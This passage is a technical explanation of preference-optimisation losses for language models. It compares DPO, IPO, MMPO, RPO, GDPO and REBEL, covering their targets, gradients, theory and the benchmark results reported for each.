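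In preference data for language models, though, many answers appear in only one pair, so the model can fit each pair's target without compromise. The clear pair and the close pair then both have a target of 0.5. With many labels on each pair, the IPO loss would be lowest at p − ½, which is 0.45 for the clear pair and 0.10 for the close one. Compared with these values, the single-label target is about right for the clear pair and five times too high for the close one. Compared with the log-odds, it is roughly right for the close pair and far too low for the clear one, at 0.5 instead of 3.0. Changing β changes how far both pairs move, but it cannot give them different targets.

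Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. In one, they trained a policy over three answers with one comparison for each pair. DPO put all the probability on the winner at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when the penalty was strong. The result confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether a constant target works well for a language model.

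### From quality scores to soft labels

Kim and colleagues give each pair its own target. Their method, margin matching preference optimisation (MMPO), has three steps:

1. Subtract the rejected answer's quality score from the chosen answer's score. Call the difference m.
2. Turn m into a soft label, p = σ(γm), which stands for the probability that people would prefer the chosen answer. The constant γ sets how much log-odds one point of score is worth.
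3. Train with the cross-entropy loss, −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u).

Kim and colleagues call m a margin, but unlike ODPO, which subtracts its offset from u inside the logistic function, they do not subtract m there. Their loss has the same form as the average DPO loss for a pair with many labels, so it is lowest where σ(u) = p, which here means u = γm.

Suppose a judge rates the two responses in the clear pair 9 and 4, and those in the close pair 8 and 7. Then m is 5 for the clear pair and 1 for the close pair. The table gives the target for u at four values of γ, with the soft label in brackets.

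| γ | Clear pair, m = 5 | Close pair, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 (0.88) | 0.4 (0.60) |
| 0.6 | 3.0 (0.95) | 0.6 (0.65) |
| 1.1 | 5.5 (0.996) | 1.1 (0.75) |
| 2.2 | 11.0 (0.99998) | 2.2 (0.90) |

A γ of 0.4 gives the close pair its true gap but makes the clear pair's gap too small. A γ of 0.6 gives the clear pair its true gap but makes the close pair's too large. As γ rises, every soft label approaches 1 and MMPO approaches DPO. Kim and colleagues used 1.1 and 2.2 for the two sizes of model they trained on ratings of this kind.

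The targets also constrain close pairs much more than clear ones, because the loss hardly penalises a policy for overshooting a clear pair's finite target. If that target is 3.0, training widens the gap with a strength of 0.45 when u is zero, but narrows it with a strength of only 0.045 when u is 6.0. If the target is 5.5, training never narrows the gap with a strength above 0.004.

### How MMPO performed

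Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Gemma, Google's family of open models, first on ordinary dialogues and then on one of two preference data sets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training examples with GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 10. SHP contains replies to Reddit posts, each scored by its upvotes minus its downvotes. The table gives scores on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

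| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

On SHP, DPO made the 7B model worse and MMPO made it better, possibly because many of the preferences in the data were narrow. The two replies were at most two votes apart in a quarter of the pairs and at most seven apart in half of them, while the largest lead was 43,000. With γ at 0.3, a lead of two votes gives a soft label of 0.65 and a lead of 27 gives 0.9997, so MMPO softened the labels on the narrow leads and treated the widest quarter almost exactly as DPO does. For two replies about the *Terminator* films with 142 and 140 votes, the DPO model's implied probability that the first was better was 0.96, and the MMPO model's was 0.69.

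The gains on UltraFeedback are too small to be strong evidence for MMPO. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of pairs with tied ratings and ran DPO again, its score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Tied pairs give almost no information about which answer is better, so the 0.47 fall suggests that scores vary between runs by more than MMPO's lead of 0.13. Kim and colleagues also picked each model's best checkpoint by its MT-bench score, which makes small differences harder to trust. Conservative DPO, which uses the same soft label for all pairs, scored 7.12. IPO scored 6.50, lower than the model scored before any preference training.

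The evidence for MMPO is stronger on RewardBench. When answers were ranked by implicit reward, the 7B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 75.6 with MMPO and 73.0 with DPO, and the 2B model scored 62.3 with MMPO and 59.4 with DPO. The 7B model's largest gain over DPO was on older sets of human preferences, where accuracy rose from 58.3 to 67.7, but its accuracy on safety fell from 73.7 to 71.1.

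Kim and colleagues also used those older preference sets to check calibration. They grouped the 7B models' predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The DPO model was overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others, and the MMPO model had a much lower average calibration error. Soft labels would reduce overconfidence even if the ratings were uninformative, so this result alone doesn't show that the model learned how strong each preference was.

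The changes during training also fit the theory. In the third pass through UltraFeedback, the DPO model's gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell, while the MMPO model's gaps stayed moderate and its score rose. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used reward models to pick the best of n answers. The quality of the selected answer peaked at n = 64 with ordinary training but was still improving at n = 256 with MMPO.

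### Reward-aware Preference Optimization

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced a method with a different name and the same gradient. Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) takes its scores from a reward model. Write b = η(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) for the reward gap multiplied by a constant η. The loss is

L(u) = σ(b) log(σ(b)/σ(u)) + (1 − σ(b)) log((1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(u))).

This is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability σ(b) and one that does so with probability σ(u). It is zero when u = b. Separating the logarithms gives

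L(u) = [−σ(b) log σ(u) − (1 − σ(b)) log σ(−u)] + [σ(b) log σ(b) + (1 − σ(b)) log σ(−b)].

The first bracket is MMPO's cross-entropy with the soft label σ(b). The second doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect training. RPO and MMPO are therefore the same objective whenever η times the reward gap equals γm.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later treated this loss as one member of a family in which the developer chooses a target and a way to measure distance from it. The family includes DPO, which uses an infinite target and the coin divergence, and IPO, which uses a constant target of one half and squared distance.

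NVIDIA wanted to stop DPO from "unlearning" good answers that had narrowly lost. Its engineers had seen DPO lower the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers, even when the chosen answers were good. A finite target helps because training stops widening the gap between two answers of similar quality once it reaches the target. Both probabilities can still fall, so the engineers added a small extra loss that raises the probability of the chosen answer.

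NVIDIA first trained Nemotron-4 340B with DPO on 160,000 examples, then ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 examples with η fixed at 1. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference policy.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | RPO round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, corrected version | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
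| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

Scores were higher on all four benchmarks after three rounds of RPO than after DPO. However, the RPO rounds also used nearly twice as many examples, a looser filter on the chosen answers and a fresh reference policy each time. NVIDIA does not report a further round of DPO under the same conditions, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the reward gaps. Sun and colleagues later ran a controlled comparison and found that DPO and RPO performed similarly on a fixed data set.

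A finite target limits the gap in each round of training, but not the total gap over repeated rounds. A pair whose target is 3.0 can reach it in the first round, but u returns to zero when the new reference policy replaces the old one. After three rounds on the same pair, the total gap relative to the original model could be 9.0, the same effect as one round with β at a third of its value.

NVIDIA kept using RPO in its next generation of models. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that two rounds of it raised a 49-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. In these rounds the model generated new answers during training and a reward model scored them, so the gain again did not come from the choice of loss alone.

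### Soft labels from votes

A soft label can also come from agreement between annotators. If seven people in ten choose an answer, its label is 0.7, and the developer doesn't need γ to convert a score. Furuta and colleagues (2024) define soft labels this way in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, although their experiments used a language model instead of people. They showed Google's PaLM 2-L two answers and recorded the probability that it would name each one as better. They then swapped the order of the answers and averaged the results.

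With accurate labels of this kind, cross-entropy would recover the true gaps of both example pairs, but Furuta and colleagues argue against using it. They replace the chosen answer's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average, π(y⁺)^p · π(y⁻)^(1−p), and swap the exponents for the rejected answer. They do the same for the reference policy. The exponents then combine into a single factor:

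L(u) = −log σ((2p − 1)u).

They call this method geometric DPO, or GDPO. When p is 0.5 the factor is zero, and the pair has no effect on training. For any higher p, the loss keeps falling as u grows, so GDPO has no finite target even though it uses soft labels. The table compares how strongly the two losses widen the gap, and negative numbers mean that training narrows it.

| Pair and loss | Gap 0 | Gap 0.4 | Gap 3.0 | Gap 6.0 |
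|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair, cross-entropy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Clear pair, GDPO | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Close pair, cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| Close pair, GDPO | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The two losses start with the same push. Cross-entropy stops pushing when the gap reaches its target, while GDPO continues. Furuta and colleagues describe GDPO as reducing the effect of nearly equal answers, which is true early in training. But at a gap of 6.0, GDPO pushes the close pair more than ten times as hard as the clear one, because a smaller 2p − 1 also makes the push fade more slowly.

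Furuta and colleagues argue against cross-entropy because a model can predict preferences accurately and still write worse answers. Their example has 100 possible answers with steadily rising rewards, and training data clustered around one low-reward answer and one high-reward answer. Cross-entropy recovered the preferences accurately, but the policy's most probable answer still had a low reward. DPO and GDPO moved more probability to the high-reward answers. Furuta and colleagues see this as a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good answers, since developers often make a model produce its most probable text.

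The example doesn't show a fault in the finite target, though. A policy with accurate rewards and a fixed β is the optimum of the reward objective, and it stays near common answers because the KL penalty is strong. Lowering β would move it towards the high-reward answers without distorting the gaps.

Still, the language-model results favour GDPO. One task was to write plans for everyday activities such as going to the cinema, and many of the training pairs had only a slight preference for one plan over the other. Against plans by GPT-4, the cross-entropy model won 35.7% of comparisons, DPO won 66.2% and GDPO won 72.4%. The models ranked in the same order on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with win rates against PaLM 2-L of 83.3%, 86.2% and 88.9%. PaLM 2-L both labelled the training pairs and judged the comparisons, so human judges might have seen smaller differences.

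IPO won 91.1% of comparisons on the helpfulness dialogues, more than DPO or GDPO, but only 31.5% against GPT-4's plans. Together with its weak MT-bench score, these results suggest that a constant target works well on some data sets and badly on others.

Kim and colleagues found that cross-entropy on soft labels beat DPO, and Furuta and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that Furuta and colleagues used softer labels. With γ at 1.1, a three-point difference in rating gives a label of 0.96, so MMPO mainly softened the labels of pairs with close ratings. Furuta and colleagues used the judge's probabilities unchanged and built data sets in which many of them lay between 0.7 and 0.9. If a finite target is low and β is not low enough to compensate, the policy may stay too close to the reference.

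### Ratings are not log-odds

MMPO and RPO treat a difference in score as a difference in log-odds, up to a constant factor. But a judge's scores of 8 for one answer and 7 for another don't measure how many people would prefer the first. Nemotron's reward model has the same problem, because NVIDIA trained it to predict ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Fixing η at 1 then assumes that a one-point difference in combined rating equals one unit of log-odds.

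γ can correct the unit. A developer with ratings and repeated choices for the same pairs could fit the value of γ that best predicts the choices. Kim and colleagues instead tuned γ for accuracy on held-out pairs, which measures whether the policy ranks answers correctly but not whether its gaps have the right size. On UltraFeedback they used 2.2 for the 2B policy, 1.1 for the 7B policy and 0.5 for reward models. If γ were purely a conversion rate for GPT-4's ratings, it would not depend on which model was learning from them. On SHP the larger policy had the larger value, 0.3 against 0.15.

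γ therefore also works as a general control on how far the policy moves, much as β does. β has a double role of its own. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) splits it into the strength of the KL penalty divided by a scale for annotator noise. Good tuning can find a useful ratio of these constants without revealing what a rating point is worth.

No single γ can make rating differences match the true gaps if the two aren't proportional. The invented ratings above differ by 5 points and 1 point, a ratio of 5, while the true gaps have a ratio of 7.5. A step from 9 to 10 may also mean more than a step from 5 to 6, and a judge may be stricter about code than about poems. Votes have a similar problem, since scores of 142 and 140 give the same m as scores of 4 and 2, though in the second pair one reply has twice the other's score.

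Ties in a judge's scores lose information that γ cannot restore, since γ times zero is zero. MMPO would give each tied pair a target of zero and train the policy to remove any gap it had learned between the two answers. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models that rate answers from 1 to 10 usually give chosen answers more than 8, but two of the judges gave rejected answers an average between 7 and 8, and ties were common. A wider scale doesn't necessarily help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When the same judge compared two answers directly, it nearly always picked a winner.

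A judge's ratings can contradict its own direct comparisons, an inconsistency that *TrustJudge* (2025) defines and measures. When the ratings put a pair in the wrong order, a larger γ worsens the error by raising the target for that pair.

One alternative is to train the judge to state probabilities directly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes two ways to do this. If many people have labelled each pair, the judge learns to state the share who chose each answer. If each pair has only one label, the judge learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is a scoring rule whose average is highest when the stated probability matches the true frequency. Either method gives a soft label without γ, but the label is only as accurate as the judge's calibration on new prompts.

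For graded labels, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose both margins and soft labels by hand. Assigning 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four grades, for example, has no basis in a model of how annotators use those grades. They propose to learn the boundaries between grades along with the reward model. If a grade covers reward gaps from a to b, the probability that an annotator gives that grade to a pair with gap g is

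σ(b − g) − σ(a − g).

Suppose training places "slightly better" between 0.5 and 1.5. The loss for a pair with that grade is then lowest when the gap is 1.0, the midpoint. The top grade has no upper boundary, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If the model already puts every training pair within the right boundaries, doubling all the gaps and boundaries lowers the loss further, so the scale can also grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore have to add regularisation, and its strength again influences the size of the gaps. On held-out data, their reward models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

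With better calibration, a developer would still have to decide whether how far the policy moves should depend on how many people prefer an answer or on how much better they think it is. The votes and the ratings can both be accurate and still give very different targets. For the two biographies that differ by one misspelled name, a soft label from near-unanimous votes gives a target of about 3.0, whereas the ratings give 0.22 with γ at 1.1.

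## REBEL and regression onto reward gaps

REBEL takes each pair's target from a reward model's scores, as RPO does, but penalises the distance from the target with a squared error. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) presented it in *REBEL* as a simpler form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy generates new answers, a reward model scores them, and the policy learns to predict the difference between two scores. Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), also in a paper called *REBEL*, described an unrelated robotics method that changes how a robot's reward function is learned from human preferences.

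### Deriving the squared loss

The derivation starts from the same reward objective as DPO, except that the reference is the current policy π_t instead of the model as it stood before preference training. In round t, the next policy should maximise

E[r(y)] − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

The step size η corresponds to 1/β, so a larger η lets the policy move further. As before, the objective has an exact solution:

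π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η r(y)) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/η) log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) + (1/η) log Z.

A neural network can satisfy this equation only approximately, and not for every possible text. A developer could still train it by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, if it were not for Z, which is a sum over all texts. Gao and colleagues remove Z in the same way as DPO. They take two answers to one prompt, y and y′, and subtract one equation from the other. Because Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels. What remains on the policy's side is the implicit reward gap, with 1/η in place of β and the current policy as the reference:

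u = (1/η) [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_t(y′))].

The loss is the squared difference between this gap and the reward model's gap:

L(u) = (u − (r(y) − r(y′)))².

IPO uses the same squared loss, but with a constant one half in place of REBEL's reward gap. REBEL also doesn't distinguish between chosen and rejected answers, because swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of both gaps and leaves the loss unchanged. If the two scores tie, the target is zero. In REBEL, unlike in MMPO, this only means that the odds between the two answers should stay the same in this round.

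### The algorithm

1. The developer supplies a reward function r, a starting policy π₀, a step size η and a base distribution μ, which is the source of the second answer in each pair.
2. In round t, the developer draws a batch of prompts.
3. For each prompt, the current policy π_t writes y, and y′ comes from μ.
4. The reward function scores both answers.
5. Starting from the weights of π_t, gradient descent lowers the sum of the squared losses over the batch.
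6. The result is π_{t+1}. It writes the answers in the next round and is also the new reference.

The base distribution can be a fixed data set, such as answers written by people, so that each pair contains one answer from the data set and one from the current policy. It can also be the current policy, which then writes both answers. Gao and colleagues used the current policy in most of their experiments. In one experiment, the policy wrote five answers to each prompt and they kept the ones with the highest and lowest scores, which widens the reward gaps.

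Because the reference changes each round, the total gap keeps growing, as it does under RPO. After T rounds of exact updates, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(Tη r(y)).

In most of the language experiments, Gao and colleagues limited the total movement with a second penalty, which they put inside the reward. If s(y) is the reward model's score, the reward becomes

r(y) = s(y) − γ log(π_t(y) / π₀(y)), with γ at 0.05.

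With exact updates, the policy stops changing only when this adjusted reward is the same for every answer. That happens when π is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/γ), which is the solution of the original reward objective with β equal to γ. So γ determines the final policy, and η controls how fast the policy moves toward it. For the clear pair, the log-odds would eventually change by 3.0/0.05, or 60. With η at 1, each round would make 5% of the remaining change.

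### One regression step on each example pair

Suppose the reward model's gaps are 3.0 for the clear pair and 0.4 for the close pair, η is 1, there is no second penalty, and the current policy is equally likely to write either answer. The table shows how strongly training widens the gap u, calculated as 2(r(y) − r(y′) − u). Negative numbers mean training narrows it.

| | Clear pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
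| Loss at the start of the round | 9.00 | 0.16 |
| Push at gap 0 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Push at gap 0.4 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Push at gap 3.0 | 0 | −5.2 |
| Push at gap 6.0 | −6.0 | −11.2 |
| Odds after a perfect fit | 20 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Odds after a second perfect round | 400 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

Unlike the cross-entropy loss of MMPO and RPO, the squared loss penalises overshooting on the clear pair as heavily as undershooting.

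However, the push under the squared loss grows in proportion to the error without limit, while under cross-entropy it never exceeds 1. Under the squared loss, a pair with a reward gap of 10 starts with a push of 20, which is 25 times the close pair's. The pairs with the widest reward gaps therefore influence training the most under REBEL, and some of those gaps may be wide because the reward model made a mistake.

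### Perfect regression is mirror descent

Mirror descent is an optimisation method that improves a policy in rounds. Each round finds the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty, here the KL divergence, for moving away from the current policy. The exact update above is therefore one such round.

To see that a perfect regression produces the same update, suppose the loss is zero for every pair of answers to a prompt. We can then rearrange the terms so that each side depends on one answer:

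(1/η) log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) − r(y) = (1/η) log(π_{t+1}(y′) / π_t(y′)) − r(y′).

This can hold for every pair only if both sides equal a constant c. The result is therefore the exact update, π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η r(y) + ηc), where c makes the probabilities sum to one.

With mirror descent, the expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and after T rounds the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to 1/T. This bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which matters because there are astronomically many possible texts. But these guarantees require zero error on every pair, including pairs that nobody has sampled. Gao and colleagues describe this as an extremely strong condition, well beyond what supervised learning can promise.

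### One Gauss-Newton step is natural policy gradient

Natural policy gradient is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each step changes the policy's probabilities, rather than its weights. Gao and colleagues show that this algorithm solves an approximate version of REBEL's regression.

Write g(y) for the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the weights at the start of the round, and δ for the change in the weights. For a small change, log(π(y) / π_t(y)) is approximately g(y)·δ. Putting this into the loss gives

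((1/η)(g(y) − g(y′))·δ − (r(y) − r(y′)))².

This is an ordinary linear regression with δ as the unknown. Solving it is one step of the Gauss-Newton method, which replaces a curved model with a straight-line approximation and finds the best fit exactly. If the current policy writes both answers, the solution is

δ = η F⁺ E[g(y) A(y)].

Here A(y) is the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward for the prompt. F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ, and F⁺ is its generalised inverse. The terms that mix the two answers disappear because g(y) averages to zero under the policy, which leaves the formula for natural policy gradient.

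For a model with 8 billion weights, F has 64 billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. Gao and colleagues instead reduce the squared loss with AdamW, a standard optimiser that needs only ordinary gradients. Their implementation of REBEL is therefore not natural policy gradient and may not converge as fast.

### The first gradient step and RLOO

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples an answer and raises its log probability in proportion to its reward. If all rewards are high, this raises the probability of every sampled answer, good or bad, and training becomes noisy. Developers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to language models. In RLOO, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Lambert explains that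 leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the gradient unbiased, meaning correct on average.

With two answers, the baseline for each one is simply the other's reward. RLOO then moves the weights along

½ (r(y) − r(y′)) (g(y) − g(y′)).

At the start of a REBEL round u is zero, and the first gradient step on the loss moves the weights along

(2/η) (r(y) − r(y′)) (g(y) − g(y′)).

When the current policy writes both answers, REBEL's first gradient step on a batch has the same direction as RLOO's. With only one step per batch before sampling new answers, REBEL is RLOO with two answers and a different learning rate. The two methods differ only from the second step on the same batch, when REBEL's gradient shrinks as the policy's gap approaches the reward gap.

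Gao and colleagues also argue that REBEL should do better than RLOO because it rescales the gradient with the Fisher information matrix. That is true of the Gauss-Newton version, but not of the version they ran. In their summarisation experiments they made four passes over each batch, so any advantage more likely comes from REBEL's updates shrinking as the policy fits the reward gaps.

### The regret bound

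Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee that allows for errors in the regression. They assume that in every round the average squared error is at most ε on pairs of the kind that training samples, with one answer from π_t and the other from μ. They then compare REBEL with any other policy π*. Let C be the largest value of π*(y)/μ(y) over all prompts and answers. With a suitable η, at least one of the policies from the T rounds has an expected reward that falls short of π*'s by no more than

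2A √(log N / T) + √(10 C ε).

N is the number of possible answers, and A is a limit on how much the rewards implied by the policy's updates can differ from their average. The shortfall is called regret.

The first term comes from stopping after T rounds, and quadrupling T halves it. The log N comes from assuming that the starting policy gives every answer the same probability, which is far from true of a trained language model. The same proof works for any starting policy if we replace log N with the KL divergence of π* from π₀, which is usually much smaller. Suppose π* always gives the best answer and the starting model gives that answer once in 100 attempts. The divergence is then log 100, or 4.6, and with A at 1 the first term is 0.43 after 100 rounds.

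The second term combines the regression error with coverage. Training measures the error on answers from π_t and μ, but π* may favour answers that π_t and μ rarely produce, and the policy's predictions could be much worse on those. C limits how much worse they can be. If C is 10 and the typical error is 0.1, so that ε is 0.01, the second term is 1.0, which is more than twice the close pair's gap.

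For language models, C can be enormous. If each token in a 53-token summary is 1.5 times as probable under π* as under μ, the whole summary is about two billion times as probable. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what REBEL depends on than for predicting how well it will perform. As evidence that ε is small in practice, Gao and colleagues show that the squared error stayed fairly low during training of a summarisation model, relative to rewards that mostly lay between −10 and 10. They do not report a measurement of C.

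When the policy writes both answers, μ also changes from round to round, so good answers must remain probable enough throughout training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that the original analysis assumes this coverage, and they prove that it holds for a simplified class of policies.

### Preferences that form cycles

Gao and colleagues extend REBEL to preferences that form cycles, which no reward model can represent. They replace the reward with a preference model, which estimates the probability P(y, z) that people prefer answer y to answer z. Write l(y, z) = 2P(y, z) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The current policy writes a third answer z, and the target becomes

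l(y, z) − l(y′, z).

Averaged over z, this target is the difference between how well y and y′ do against the policy's own answers. Like IPO's win rates, these rewards have a limited range, so near-unanimous preferences can't produce huge targets. If the policy splits its probability evenly between the two answers in a pair, the average target is 0.9 for the clear pair and 0.2 for the close pair. If preferences among three answers form a symmetrical cycle and the policy is equally likely to write each one, every target averages zero and the policy doesn't change.

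The aim in this setting is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A similar regret bound holds, but it requires much broader coverage because the policy has to do well against every possible opponent. Gao and colleagues did not test this version, and all their experiments use reward scores.

### Summarising Reddit posts

The main experiments used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. Gao and colleagues trained language models from the open Pythia family at three sizes. Each model had already been trained to imitate the human summaries and was paired with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the human ones on 600 posts.

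The table compares REBEL with several other methods, giving each method's win rate against the human summaries, in per cent, and its KL divergence from the starting model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning method for preference training at the time, trains a second network to predict rewards and clips updates that would change an answer's probability too much. Iterative DPO follows the same procedure as REBEL, including the moving reference, but uses only which answer scored higher. Plain DPO learns from a fixed set of human comparisons.

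| Method | 1.4B win rate | 1.4B KL | 2.8B win rate | 2.8B KL | 6.9B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9 | – | 28.2 | – | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 29.6 | 53.7 | 64.3 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 29.7 | 63.1 | 28.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 29.3 | 67.4 | 27.2 | 77.6 |
| REINFORCE | – | – | – | – | 70.7 |
| RLOO, two answers | – | – | – | – | 74.2 |
| RLOO, four answers | – | – | – | – | 77.9 |
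| REBEL | 55.1 | 32.6 | 70.2 | 29.0 | 78.1 |

The comparison with iterative DPO is the most informative, because both methods learn from new answers and the same reward model. REBEL leads by 7.9 points at 1.4B and 7.1 at 2.8B. It moved the policy slightly further from the starting model, but the difference in KL at 2.8B is too small to be an obvious explanation for the lead. This is good evidence that something in REBEL's loss helps, but the reward gap may not be the only cause, because iterative DPO ran with β = 0.05 and REBEL with the equivalent of β = 1.

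The reward model's scores are harder to reconcile with the win rates. At 2.8B, the average score was 2.44 for REBEL and 2.37 for both PPO and iterative DPO, yet PPO's win rate was 4.3 points above iterative DPO's. The average score did not capture much of the difference in quality behind GPT-4's preferences.

REBEL leads PPO by about three points at the two smaller model sizes. With 600 posts, a win rate varies by about two points by chance, so this lead is weak evidence at best. At 6.9B, the best methods perform almost equally well. Gao and colleagues took the PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO figures at that size from other papers, and REBEL's 0.2-point lead over RLOO with four answers is much smaller than the 1.7-point standard deviation between REBEL's own runs.

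#### The effect of the step size

Gao and colleagues also varied η for the 2.8B model:

| Measure | η = 0.3 | η = 0.7 | η = 1.0 | η = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 55.5 | 59.9 | 70.2 | 62.5 |
| KL | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| Reward score | 1.37 | 1.60 | 2.44 | 1.76 |

If the updates were exact, a larger η would move the policy further in each round. The results follow this pattern up to η = 1.0, but at 2.0 the policy moved much less, so the regression was noticeably inexact for at least one of these settings. At η = 0.3 and 0.7, REBEL had a lower win rate than iterative DPO, so its advantage depends on choosing η well.

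### Chat models

In a larger test, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the prompts from UltraFeedback. In each of three rounds, the policy generated five answers to every prompt, and they kept the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. They also trained a DPO model on the pairs from REBEL's first round.

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | REBEL round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
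|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 22.9 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 22.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| MT-bench | 8.10 | 8.11 | 8.13 | 8.07 | 8.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 50.3 | 49.8 |

After one round, REBEL leads DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.4 points when scores are corrected for answer length, and by 0.2 points when they are not. It leads by 0.5 points on Arena-Hard and 0.02 on MT-bench. Gao and colleagues take these first-round results to show that reward gaps are more useful than yes-or-no labels, but most of the evidence comes from the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score.

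The AlpacaEval 2 score improves in the second round, but the Arena-Hard score falls from 34.5 to 30.4 and then to 30.0, below DPO's. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the training prompts. Setting γ to zero in this experiment may also have contributed, because it removed the second penalty and left nothing to tie the policy to its starting point.

#### Targets out of reach

The settings of the Llama-3 experiment also change what it tests. Gao and colleagues recommend starting with η at 1 because it gave the best results in all their experiments. Yet they list η for Llama-3 as one million in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third.

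To match a reward gap, the log-odds between two answers must change by η times that gap. With η at 1 million and gaps of 3.0 and 0.4, the first-round targets would be 3 million for the clear pair and 400,000 for the close pair. Training never gets close to these targets. Even if the log-odds changed by 100, the push on the close pair would fall by only 0.025%. The optimiser also adjusts for the overall size of the gradients, so dividing by a huge η doesn't stop the model from learning.

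In that first round, REBEL gave each pair a nearly constant push in proportion to its reward gap. This is a form of reweighting, and in practice it did not match the reward gaps. The comparison with DPO is therefore evidence for giving strong preferences more weight, but it is little evidence about finite targets. By the third round the targets would be 300 and 40, and the model might be able to reach the close pair's target. The summarisation runs, with η at 1, are the better test of gap matching.

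#### OpenChat and image generation

Gao and colleagues also used REBEL to train the last four layers of OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with η set to 1. They compared the result with Starling-LM-7B-alpha, which other researchers had trained from OpenChat-3.5 using the same reward model but a different method, APA. REBEL scored 8.06 on MT-bench, compared with 7.43 for APA and 7.69 for the original model. On AlpacaEval 2, REBEL scored 17.3 to APA's 14.7 with the length correction, but 12.8 to APA's 14.2 without it.

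REBEL can also train image generators. In another experiment, a generator drew 45 kinds of animal, and the reward came from a model that predicts how people rate pictures. REBEL improved faster than a simplified version of PPO at first, but both ended at about the same level. REBEL's learning rate was three times as high, which could account for some of its early speed.

### Time and memory

On the summarisation task, Gao and colleagues found that REBEL was faster and needed less memory than the two methods with win rates similar to its own, PPO and RLOO (with four answers per prompt). PPO has to update two networks, and RLOO has to generate twice as many answers as REBEL.

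The memory advantage did not carry over to mathematics. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of REBEL's inventors, trained Qwen2.5 models to solve competition problems and compared REBEL with PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. The table gives their results for the 7B model.

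| Method | Training hours | Peak memory used | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8% | 74.4 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8% | 73.2 |
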